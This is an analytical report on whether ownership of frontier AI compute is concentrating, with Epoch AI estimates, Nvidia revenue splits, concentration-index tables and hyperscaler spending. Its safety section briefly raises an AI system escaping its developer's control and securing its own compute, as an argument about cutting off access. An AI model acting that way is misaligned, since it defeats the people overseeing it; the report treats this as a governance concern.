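# Is frontier AI compute becoming more or less concentrated? Neoclouds, sovereign programs, the Gulf and China

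## What counts as frontier compute and why its ownership matters

Frontier AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run the most capable AI models. It comes from large data centers with specialized chips that are recent and numerous enough for that work. A few American companies own most of it. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a data release from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five of them hold over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Specialist cloud companies, national governments, Gulf states and Chinese firms are also adding chips, so the five companies' share could rise or fall. That share matters for AI safety because whoever controls the chips can decide, within limits, which AI systems run.

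### Accelerators and large data centers

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI calculations. Training and using a neural network both require vast numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first developed to draw images, are good at this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training. Nvidia is still the largest seller of accelerators. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with the chip company Broadcom. Amazon designs Trainium, AMD sells competing GPUs, and Huawei sells its Ascend chips mainly in China.

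Frontier developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run their models. Models improve fairly predictably as developers put more compute into training, and a large training run needs thousands of accelerators working as a single system. After training, a popular model runs as many copies at once, each of which occupies chips, and researchers want more chips for experiments on the next model.

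The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and distance slows the exchange, so companies usually put them in one building or campus. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes warehouses of chips that draw as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years. Nvidia's chief executive has put sales outside China of the generation that includes its H100 chip at 4 million units for $100 billion, or about $25,000 a chip by Epoch AI's calculation. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $2.5 billion, excluding the building, cables and electricity. Few organizations can spend that much, which partly explains why ownership is concentrated.

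### Counting in H100-equivalents

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a plain count of chips misleads. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a flagship chip that first shipped in late 2022. The conversion uses each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers that take up only eight binary digits each:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

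Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI counts one million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). A company with a million TPUv7s and a million H100s would hold 3.3 million H100e. For a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. One H100e is roughly two quadrillion 8-bit operations per second.

The unit makes the largest sites comparable. Epoch AI counts 1,475,000 H100e at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, and 1,019,000 at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI.

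Peak speed comes from a specification sheet, and a chip can reach it only if memory supplies data fast enough and the software is good. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, an advantage that helps most when a model is answering users. Epoch AI nonetheless groups the two chips together, partly because Nvidia does not publish separate sales for them. It also mostly ignores networking when counting chips, although it calls networking "vitally important" for building clusters. A total of 100,000 H100e could therefore describe one well-connected campus or chips scattered across a thousand offices, and only the campus could train a frontier model. Epoch AI also cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips "may not reflect real-world performance". These limitations matter little when the gap is as wide as that between a hyperscaler and a small cloud company, but they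 matter a good deal when two owners with different chips have similar totals.

### Who holds the chips

The largest holders are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data center fleets: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. As of April 2026, all except Meta were major cloud companies, renting computers to others as well as using them. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale, are newer and smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

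Frontier labs develop the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI (2026), while Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips and has to share them with Google's cloud customers and other products.

State programs pursue "sovereign AI". CSET's *Securing the future of trusted semiconductor supply chains* describes this as the idea that national governments should develop, control and govern AI themselves. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the term ill-defined, and Epoch AI's finding that companies rather than states seem to own most of the chips in such projects supports that view. In the Gulf, state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building data centers with American suppliers and partners. Chinese companies buy Huawei's chips and whatever foreign chips American export rules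 allow them. In Epoch AI's figures, "China" means these companies, not the Chinese government.

The categories overlap, since a neocloud can build a data center that a government then presents as sovereign. These holders all operate openly and answer to some government. Their accelerators make up the legitimate compute base, which excludes smuggled chips.

### Four layers of control over one chip

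Owning a chip and deciding what it computes are different things, and up to four parties can have a say.

The owner bought the chip and can sell or move it. Ownership isn't always clear, because a data center developer or outside investors may own part of a cluster through a joint venture, or lenders may hold it as collateral. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. The operator runs the data center or the cloud service on top of it, so it can cut off a customer. The user runs programs on the chip. When a lab rents chips, Epoch AI counts the cloud company as their owner.

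The last layer is jurisdiction, which several governments may claim at once. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out two principles of international law that matter for data centers. A state has authority over what happens within its borders (the territorial principle) and over its own companies when they act abroad (the nationality principle). The United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to hand over data on government request, wherever it is stored.

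To see how often this second kind of claim could arise, Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share was 56% of value. These are rough numbers from public reports, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value. They also stress that a legal claim does not by itself give a government control of a cluster. Its ability to restrict the cluster's use depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

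A data center campus near Narvik, in the Norwegian Arctic, has a different party at almost every layer. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* lists Nscale, a London neocloud, as the likely owner of the chips and Microsoft as the likely user. Satellite images from July 2026 showed no sign of a working building, but Epoch AI projected 265,000 H100e there by the end of the year. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reported that construction of three buildings with 100 megawatts of capacity would run into 2027.

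In 2025 OpenAI announced the campus as "Stargate Norway" with Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker, and planned to take about half the capacity as a direct customer. The talks ended without a contract, and in April 2026 Microsoft, which had already committed $6.2 billion at the site, agreed to rent another 30,000 Nvidia chips there from Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI now intends to rent the capacity from Microsoft under the two companies' existing $250 billion cloud contract.

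The operator is harder to identify. Nscale (2026) announced that it alone would manage the project, but Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that Nscale and Nordkraft, a regional energy group, formed a joint venture to manage the facilities. Microsoft would also be an operator under Richardson and colleagues' definition, because it provides a cloud service on the chips. Norway has a claim to jurisdiction through territory, Britain through Nscale, and the United States through Microsoft and OpenAI.

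Several parties could stop a particular model from running at Narvik. OpenAI could shut it down, Microsoft could close OpenAI's account, and Nscale or its partner could cut the power. Norwegian authorities might order the site to close, and American authorities might give Microsoft an order without dealing with Norway. A table of chip owners would list only Nscale, and it would not have changed when Microsoft replaced OpenAI as the direct customer.

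Customers can change quickly. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 as the main customer of Nscale's first British data center, which could not get power in time. Microsoft then declined an option to more than double its contract at Nscale's Texas site, according to the Financial Times, which the article cites. Nscale is also building a data center at Glomfjord, elsewhere in Norway, for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, according to *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (EconoTimes, 2026). The owner and the host country are the same as at Narvik, but the Glomfjord arrangement includes no American cloud company that Washington could instruct.

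### Why concentration matters for AI safety

The usual argument for governing AI through its hardware is that chips are physical, so nobody can copy them as easily as data, algorithms or a trained model. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters are easy to detect, their owners can deny others access, computing power is easy to measure, and very few companies make the chips. Governments could therefore use compute to see who is building advanced AI, steer resources towards beneficial uses and enforce rules.

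That argument refers to concentration in manufacturing. Concentration in ownership is separate, and it affects controllability after the chips leave the factory, meaning how much of the compute base someone can locate, monitor, restrict or redirect, how quickly, and with how many decisions.

If ten companies hold nearly all frontier compute, they could together deny it to a criminal group or to an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. With ten thousand companies, the least careful one may be enough to keep the system running. Cutting off access quickly could matter a great deal. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once an uncontrolled AI can replicate and secure its own compute or energy.

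A small group of owners could also use their chips for defense, for instance to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that this may not always be enough, because designing and releasing a biological weapon with AI might be much easier than producing and distributing a vaccine, even if public institutions had far more compute than the attacker. Some dangerous models also need so little compute that control over large clusters would not affect them, a limit that Sastry and colleagues accept.

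The case against concentration begins with the same powers. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies to compute the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's idea that whoever controls the hub of a network can observe everyone who depends on it and cut any of them off. Owners can use these powers as well against a political opponent or a commercial rival as against a criminal. They also influence AI without cutting anyone off. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that control of compute gives them the power to set priorities for what developers build and how they test it. Sastry and colleagues themselves list the centralization of power among the risks of compute governance.

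Large owners of compute can enable harm without intending it. An intruder or a dishonest employee at one of them might gain access to millions of H100e, while the same breach at a small cloud company would yield a few thousand. A dangerous AI might also originate inside one of the largest owners, several of which develop frontier models. The company that ought to cut it off would then be the one that had built it, was perhaps earning money from it, and had already failed to notice the problem.

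The number of owners also does not determine how many governments must act to regulate the chips. One order from Washington might bind thirty American neoclouds, while regulating five owners in five rival states would require five governments to agree. Ownership could therefore become less concentrated while control remained as concentrated as before. The chips could also become harder to govern because of new customers and host countries, even if ownership remained equally concentrated.

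## How ownership is measured and what the figures show

Two sets of figures on whether ownership is becoming more concentrated seem to conflict. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. But Nvidia's accounts show that large cloud and internet companies' share of its data center revenue fell from 69% in the quarter ending October 2025 to 56% a year later. Part of the explanation is that Epoch AI estimates the total stock of chips that owners have acquired from all the main designers since 2022, while Nvidia reports only its own sales in a single quarter.

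### How Epoch AI estimates the stock

Companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they have bought. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many each chip designer has sold and then divides them among the buyers.

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, so its sales matter most to the estimates. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by combining its quarterly revenue from AI computing with estimates of each model's price and when it went on sale. It checks the total against Nvidia's own count of shipments through October 2025, which includes 4 million chips from the H100's generation, Hopper, and 3 million from the newer Blackwell generation.

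Dividing those chips among owners takes more guesswork. For several years Nvidia told investors that its largest cloud customers brought in about half of its data center revenue, without giving a figure for each. Epoch AI uses these statements to constrain the customers' combined total, then splits it using estimates from financial analysts and research firms. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data center sales made up about 88% of that revenue, and Meta presumably bought few gaming chips, so its share of data center revenue was about 11%. But if that share had stayed the same in 2025, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia chips would have fallen, even though Meta was building AI data centers as fast as it could. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%.

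Large customers also pay less per chip, so the same revenue represents more chips. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, Epoch AI multiplies their chip counts by:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers have half the market and get a 10% discount, the correction factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which slightly raises their share.

Epoch AI uses different evidence for other owners and chips. It assigns all of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips through 2025 to the companies themselves, because it knows of no completed sales to outsiders in that period. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. It assigns most of AMD's chips to Meta and Microsoft, based on one research firm's figures for 2024, and puts Meta's share of AMD's chips in 2025 between 30% and 60%. For xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, it relies on the capacity of the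 company's data centers.

Epoch AI estimated the compute of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, mainly from its power capacity. CoreWeave disclosed 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI compared those figures with the previous year's and calculated that each GPU added in 2024 needed about 1,472 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converted the increase into chips by assuming that CoreWeave bought roughly the mix of models that Nvidia was then selling. The result was 781,000 H100e in operation, and about 70,000 more that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

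Almost every input in these calculations is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value from the plausible range for each input, calculates the result and repeats the process many times (10,000 times for CoreWeave). The headline figure is the median result, and the confidence interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

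Two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which of them owns more. Much of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, according to Epoch AI's data page, *AI Chip Owners*. If Nvidia sold more than Epoch AI estimates, both companies probably own more.

### What the count leaves out

The largest gap in the data is the group that Epoch AI labels "Other", which includes roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Epoch AI believes that neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of this, but it has no full breakdown. The gap does not affect the 71% figure, which depends only on the five companies' holdings and the world total. But without a breakdown, nobody outside the industry can say whether the rest belongs to twenty substantial companies or thousands of small ones, which matters to anyone trying to locate the chips.

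Smuggled chips hardly affect the top-five share either. They are already in the world total because Nvidia sold them, and Epoch AI assumes they came from smaller buyers rather than the hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Moving those chips from "Other" to China would add about three percentage points to China's share of just over 5% and leave the top five companies' share at 71%.

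Epoch AI also does not count the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, so the five companies' true share is probably a little higher than 71%, although both programs are far smaller than Google's or Amazon's. Its data on TPUs begins only in 2023. Any older TPUs still running in early 2024 all belonged to Google and would have been a noticeable part of the total stock, which was much smaller then. The starting share of 63% may therefore be too low, and the rise since then somewhat smaller than eight points. But coverage of other companies' chips before 2023 is also weak, so the size and even the direction of the error are uncertain.

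Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running in a data center until weeks or months later. Epoch AI's figures therefore include some chips that their owners cannot use yet. The figures exclude Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30% of a quarter's sales.

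The age of the data is a more serious problem than any of these. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's published ownership estimates still stopped at the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total for that quarter at around 20 million H100e. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks had a capacity of about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. On these figures, more than half of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 arrived after the period the ownership estimates cover.

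### The top-five share and the concentration index

The top-five share is the sum of the five largest owners' shares. It is easy to understand, but it does not reflect how ownership is divided among them. If Google bought every chip that Meta owns, CoreWeave would move into fifth place and the top-five share would rise by only about four percentage points.

Economists and antitrust authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) instead. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all owners:

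HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index squares each owner's percentage share and adds the results, so large owners count for much more than small ones. A single owner with 100% gives 10,000, and ten equal owners give 1,000. If Google bought Meta's chips, the index would rise by more than 560 points.

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists Epoch AI's approximate totals for the five hyperscalers. Those totals, the estimates for CoreWeave and xAI, and a world total of 20 million H100e are enough to calculate a rough concentration index for the end of 2025.

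| Owner | Million H100e | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| All others | 4.35 | 21.8% | 0 to 92 |
| Total | 20.0 | 100% | about 1,265 to 1,360 |

The last row gives a range because Epoch AI cannot identify some of the owners. If these owners are all tiny, they add almost nothing. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so none of them should have more than about 4.3%, which would limit their combined contribution to 92 points.

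Either way, the world's AI compute was about as concentrated as it would be with seven or eight equal owners. That is well short of highly concentrated, which the American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines define as an index above 1,800. But the threshold is meant for judging competition, and a market can have enough rivals to keep prices down even if a handful of companies could shut off most of the supply.

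The estimate of Google's TPUs affects the index more than the unknown owners do. The lower figure for the index would be about 1,160 at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for TPUs and about 1,330 at the top.

Both measures also depend on an up-to-date list of owners. Epoch AI's series follows five named companies, which were the five largest owners at the end of 2025. That ranking could change, since SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone now has more capacity than all the chips Oracle owned at that time, although Oracle has also been buying quickly.

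### Nvidia's split of its revenue

The best evidence for 2026 comes from Nvidia, which has divided its data center revenue into two groups since the quarter to April 2026. "Hyperscale" consists of public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" is everything else, which would normally include neoclouds, national projects and ordinary businesses. Nvidia also applied the split to earlier quarters, back to the quarter to April 2024.

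One quarter later, Nvidia moved one company from the second group into Hyperscale, saying that the company's business model had changed, and revised the figures for all earlier quarters to match. Nvidia did not name the company, but the difference between the original and revised figures shows how much the company had spent.

The table gives the Hyperscale share of data center revenue in both versions. For the quarter to October 2026, the total comes from Nvidia, and the split comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing.

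| Quarter to | Data center revenue ($ billion) | Hyperscale share, first version | Hyperscale share, revised | Revenue moved ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 22.6 | 47% | 48% | 0.2 |
| July 2024 | 26.3 | 40% | 51% | 2.8 |
| October 2024 | 30.8 | 44% | 51% | 2.2 |
| January 2025 | 35.6 | 54% | 56% | 0.9 |
| April 2025 | 39.1 | 45% | 57% | 4.7 |
| July 2025 | 41.1 | 58% | 59% | 0.3 |
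| October 2025 | 51.2 | 59% | 69% | 4.8 |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 54% | 68% | 8.4 |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 50% | 57% | 5.2 |
| July 2026 | 89.0 | n/a | 55% | n/a |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | n/a | 56% | n/a |

Hyperscale's share peaks in the quarter to October 2025 and then falls in both versions, so how Nvidia classifies this one customer affects the size and timing of the decline but not whether it occurred. In the revised figures, the share barely moved in the quarter to January 2026. It dropped the following quarter, when Hyperscale revenue rose only from $42.2 billion to $43.1 billion while revenue from all other customers jumped from $20.1 billion to $32.2 billion. After that, the two groups grew at similar rates and the share settled at around 55%, close to its early 2025 level.

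Nvidia told investors that its revenue had diversified in the quarter to January 2026, with customers other than the hyperscalers leading the growth. That is correct in the first version of the figures, where Hyperscale accounted for only 31% of the increase over the previous quarter, but in the revised version it accounted for 64%. Much of the apparent diversification came from one customer that spent $8.4 billion in those three months, or 13% of Nvidia's data center revenue.

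In the nine quarters covered by both versions, this company bought more than $29 billion of Nvidia's data center products. In the year to January 2026 its share was about 9%, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for Amazon or Google. A buyer of that size makes ownership more concentrated whichever group Nvidia puts it in. Nvidia's categories describe types of business, so the Hyperscale share is a poor substitute for a count of the largest owners.

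The revision may mean that Epoch AI's figures need correcting, because they rely on Nvidia's older statements that large customers made up about half of revenue. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's chief financial officer said that the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers accounted for a little over 50%, and Epoch AI set its estimate for the five at 53%. That is close to the 54% in the first version and far from the revised 68%. The most likely explanation is that the company Nvidia moved is not one of Epoch AI's five. If so, the 71% needs no correction, but it leaves out a sixth buyer on a similar scale. If the company is one of the five, Epoch AI has underestimated how much the five bought.

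Nvidia's older statements do not fully match the first version either. In 2024 it said cloud providers alone had supplied roughly 45% of data center revenue in the quarter to July. The first version gives 40% for Hyperscale in the same quarter, even though that category also includes consumer internet companies such as Meta. Nvidia may have counted some smaller clouds in the 45%. A difference in definition could easily explain a change of a few points between quarters, but not the fall of about thirteen points since October 2025, unless Nvidia has moved other companies between categories without announcing it.

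### Why one share rose while the other fell

The two series cover different chips, since Nvidia's revenue excludes TPUs and Trainium, which belong almost entirely to hyperscalers. Removing Google's 4 million H100e of TPUs from both its holdings and the world total lowers the five companies' share from 71% to about 64%. Removing Amazon's chips would lower it further, and Epoch AI puts their share of Nvidia chips alone at around 60%. The series are therefore much closer than they look. A company can buy a smaller share of Nvidia's output and still increase its share of the world's compute by making its own chips.

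The two series also cover different periods. Epoch AI's estimates end in December 2025, just before most of the fall in Nvidia's revised series. In the period both cover, Nvidia's revised Hyperscale share rose from 48% to 68%, and Epoch AI's top-five share also rose.

A share of the stock changes according to a simple rule. It rises when the owners' share of new chips is above their share of existing ones, and falls when it is below:

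new share = (old chips × old share + new chips × share of new chips) ÷ all chips

The rise in the top-five share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025 implies that the five companies acquired about 72% or 73% of all the compute added in between. To keep their share in 2026, they need about 71% of new compute, including their own chips. Nvidia's 56% is not enough to determine whether they are getting that much, because that depends on how many custom chips Google and Amazon are adding.

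Each owner's share of total AI compute will quickly come to reflect its share of new purchases, because the total is growing so fast. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, 70% of the world's AI compute at any moment is less than a year old. Growth has slowed a little. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total grew at this slower rate, 60% of it would still be less than a year old. If a dominant group of owners lost most of its new business, its share of total AI compute would therefore change substantially within two or three quarters, while the same change could take years in industries with long-lived equipment, such as railways or power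 stations.

Nvidia's sales outside the Hyperscale group can still increase the compute that hyperscalers use. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and passes some of this compute on to its own customers. Nvidia would presumably record Nscale's chips at Narvik under AI Clouds, even though Microsoft has rented them. Some of the growth outside Hyperscale is therefore a change in who borrows the money and carries the risk, and the same few companies may still decide what runs on the chips. Nvidia does not publish enough data to work out how much of the growth is of this kind.

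### Where the chips are

A third dataset, which Epoch AI introduced in October 2026, measures concentration by where chips end up rather than by which company bought them. Epoch AI estimates their locations from customs records and domestic production figures. The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged (the processor and its memory are mounted together) in Taiwan, so they cross a border to reach a data center almost anywhere else. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

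This 72% is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence. The hyperscalers have many data centers abroad, and the United States also contains chips owned by neoclouds, xAI and others.

Customs data do not depend on how Nvidia classifies its customers, but they have their own errors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. The estimate for each country therefore depends on whose records the researchers believe. The amounts are small next to American imports, so they could change China's share noticeably without changing the United States' share much.

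China's share also depends on the unit used. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the database. Chinese companies rely more on slower chips, partly because of American export controls.

The same report puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026, above the average since 2022. The Hyperscale share of Nvidia's revenue fell to 55% over the same months. The two figures don't cover exactly the same chips, but together they suggest that sales were spreading to more companies but not to more countries, because many of the new buyers were putting their chips in the United States.

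The HHI is roughly four times higher for countries than for companies. With 72% in the United States, 10% in China and no other country above China, it is between about 5,300 and 5,500. The US share is similar when counted by the owner's nationality. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI are all American, and together they held about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding any American companies in "Other".

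## Spending and in-house chips at the largest cloud companies

Hyperscalers now account for 56% of Nvidia's data center sales, well short of the roughly 71% of new compute they need to keep their share of the world total. They could make up the difference by outspending everyone else and by designing their own chips, which aren't counted in Nvidia's sales. They did both on a huge scale in 2026. But Google also began selling its chips to other companies, so custom chips no longer always belong to hyperscalers.

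### Capital spending

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table shows how their full-year spending plans grew. Microsoft's third-quarter figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

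| Company | 2026 plan in January ($ billion) | 2026 plan in October ($ billion) | Spent in third quarter ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 170 | about 45 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–740 | 210+ |

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extends the 70% annual growth since that model's release in 2023 to project $770 billion for 2026. This total includes Oracle, which Fitzgerald leaves out, so Oracle would have to spend $30 billion to $50 billion for the five companies to reach it, which looks likely. Klein's *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026) adds Oracle and SpaceX to the four and finds that the six companies were spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter, or $250 billion a quarter. Subtracting the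 four companies' spending leaves around $40 billion for Oracle and SpaceX that quarter. The comparison is loose because companies define capex differently. Epoch AI counts cash spending plus new finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases.

None of the companies has given a full figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026 and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion for the four is likely, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the trend for the five companies it covers at over $1 trillion. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that financial analysts expect about $1.1 trillion on average in 2027. They expect spending to stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030, which would mean that the hyperscalers' fastest growth in spending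 is nearly over.

Not all of this money buys chips. About 65% of Google's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centers. About $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to parts of the company outside its cloud unit.

Hyperscalers' spending on Nvidia's products has grown more slowly than other buyers' spending. Between the quarter ending October 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, Nvidia's data center sales to its Hyperscale group rose by about 70%, from $35 billion to $60 billion, while its sales to everyone else nearly tripled, from $16 billion to $47 billion. If Nvidia were the only supplier, the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute would be falling.

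### Cash flow and debt

Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for their data centers out of profits with plenty left over. For the four companies in the table, free cash flow (the money operations bring in, minus capital spending) fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Google's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because it was paying a European Commission fine and building up inventory of TPU systems to sell.

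Cloud revenue is growing quickly too. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google's cloud sales rose 103% in a year and that Amazon's cloud unit took in $46 billion in the third quarter. But Amazon spent $51 billion on the unit's capital projects that quarter.

Raising spending from about $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027 would take another $270 billion, more than four times the free cash flow the four companies have left. Higher profits may cover part of that, and lenders would have to supply much of the rest. 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), a Chinese report on the third-quarter results, describes cloud companies with orders stretching into 2028 and the first negative free cash flow in years, and notes that Microsoft is issuing bonds. The Bank of England now treats the $305 billion of debt behind AI construction as a threat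 to financial stability, according to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026). Shareholders are also uneasy. Amazon's share price fell after its results despite the cloud unit's growth, according to Herrera's *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (2026).

Companies can also get data centers without paying the full cost up front. Meta has committed to invest 20% of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the facilities once they open in 2028 and 2029.

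None of the four has yet cut its plans for lack of money. Their combined guidance barely changed between July and October, and Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Cutting back would also be difficult. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) put Google's purchase commitments at $811 billion in August, and by the end of September they had reached $924 billion. Such contracts help keep the hyperscalers' share of compute high by reserving scarce chips and memory years ahead, but the companies must keep paying even if demand for AI disappoints.

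### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Google has by far the largest custom chip program. It sets the overall design of each TPU, and Broadcom turns that into a detailed layout and orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e. That was twice the capacity shipped in the previous quarter and about half the capacity of all the TPUs Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. Capacity grew faster than the number of chips, which rose by 65%, because the newer chips are faster.

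The main attraction of in-house chips is their lower cost. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays around $12,000 for a TPUv7, or roughly $5,200 per H100e. It estimates that Nvidia's B300 costs $38,000 to $49,000 when sold as part of a larger system. By Nvidia's specifications, the B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so its buyers pay $15,000 to $20,000 per H100e. Google therefore gets about three times as much rated computing power per dollar from TPUs as it would from Nvidia, though neither price includes the networking that connects the chips.

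Amazon's program is smaller. Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had installed over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Each has about two-thirds of an H100's speed, so the total is a little over 900,000 H100e. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that each chip costs Amazon about $4,000. The next model, Trainium3, went on general sale in December 2025, but Amazon had given no volumes for it by February.

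Meta and Microsoft make far fewer chips. Meta has ordered enough from Broadcom to fill one gigawatt of data centers, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2027, and expects to reach three gigawatts by the end of 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

These volumes are less certain than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut that estimate by more than 40% after Amazon's disclosure. Two months before the cut, it had raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36% because experts advised that Google switches to new TPU models faster than Epoch had assumed.

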